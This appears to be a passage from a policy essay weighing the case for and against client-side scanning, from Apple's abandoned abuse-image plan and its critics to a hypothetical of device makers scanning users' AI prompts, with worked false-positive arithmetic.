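In October 2021 Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, a group of 14 security researchers, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which argues against scanning of this kind in general. Several of its authors had helped to invent modern encryption. Their case has four main parts:

- **Scope:** Scanning software can search for any content, and the limit to abuse images is only a policy. A government can demand additions to the list, and users can't tell from the codes what the phone is looking for.
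- **Accuracy:** Offenders can study the software on their own phones and learn to alter images so that it misses them. Other people can create harmless-looking images that it flags. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted its matching program from existing iPhones and produced unrelated images with the same code.
- **Security:** The scanner gives criminals and hostile states another program to attack, and adds to the number of organisations that users must trust.
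- **Privacy:** Police normally need a specific suspicion to search someone's belongings. Client-side scanning searches everyone's device, including material its owner never shares.

Apple replied that the extracted program was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch deliberate false matches. It paused the plan in September 2021, before the paper appeared, and abandoned it in December 2022. Apple executive Erik Neuenschwander echoed the critics when he explained the decision in 2023. He wrote that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance and to demands to search for other kinds.

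Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agencies, gave the fullest reply in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Writing in a personal capacity, they found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. They argued that critics should judge particular designs, because much of the danger depends on details such as who controls the list and whether a person reviews each match. They suggested that several child-protection groups could jointly vouch for the list, so that no single government could change it. They also warned that doing nothing would cause harm, since encryption can hide abuse from companies that now detect and report it.

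Cryptographers have since shown that part of this answer is feasible. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed a way for users to verify, without seeing the images, that specified outside groups had approved every item on the list. The method would expose a secret addition by one government. It wouldn't help if the law required the groups to approve the addition, or if a government replaced them with groups it controlled.

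The replies are therefore strongest on accuracy and on secret changes to the list. The critics have the better argument about open expansion of the scope, because no cryptographic method can stop a legislature from changing the law. The weight of that danger depends on the country. A democracy with independent courts might keep a scanner limited to abuse images for decades, but phone makers sell the same product in countries without such courts, and governments there could demand the same function.

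Lawmakers have been cautious about requiring checks on the user's device. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use approved technology to find child abuse material. Ministers told Parliament that Ofcom would require this for encrypted messages only once it was technically feasible. In the EU, the European Commission proposed compulsory detection in 2022, but member states left it out of the negotiating position they agreed in November 2025.

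### Scanning prompts instead of pictures

A government that wanted to stop people from using foreign or local models for forbidden purposes could, in theory, order phone and computer makers to scan prompts. Levy and Robinson's safeguards would be much less useful for this because they suit a list of known images, which outside groups can inspect one by one. A new prompt isn't on any list, so the scanner would need a classifier to predict the user's intention, and nobody could vouch for each of its decisions in advance.

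False alarms would be a worse problem than in an office, because dangerous prompts are much rarer in the general population. As a made-up example, suppose people write a billion prompts a day and one in a million seeks help with a serious crime. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a lower false-positive rate than the 3% in the office example. Each day it would flag 900 of the 1,000 criminal prompts and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct. If every alarm were reported, police would receive about a million private conversations a day from people who had done nothing wrong.

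Apple's threshold of about 30 matches reduced this problem for abuse images, since a collector may have hundreds. Someone planning a serious crime with a chatbot might need only one useful answer, so a similar threshold could miss the most serious cases.

A scanner could instead warn the user and report nothing. Apple's Communication Safety feature already does something similar for photos on children's devices, where it detects nudity, blurs the image and offers help without telling Apple. Warning without reporting avoids most of the surveillance that Abelson and colleagues object to, and it resembles the DLP design that checks the payroll clerk's prompt on the laptop and keeps no text. A warning might help a child, or an adult about to paste in a bank password by mistake, but an adult who intends to commit a crime can dismiss it.

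Compulsory scanning is even harder to justify for local models. Apple planned to scan only photos that people were uploading to its own service, and argued that it was responsible for what it stored. A prompt to a model on a laptop never leaves the laptop, so a scanner would search text the author had shared with no one. It would also have to run on every computer that can run a model, including those whose owners can replace the operating system.
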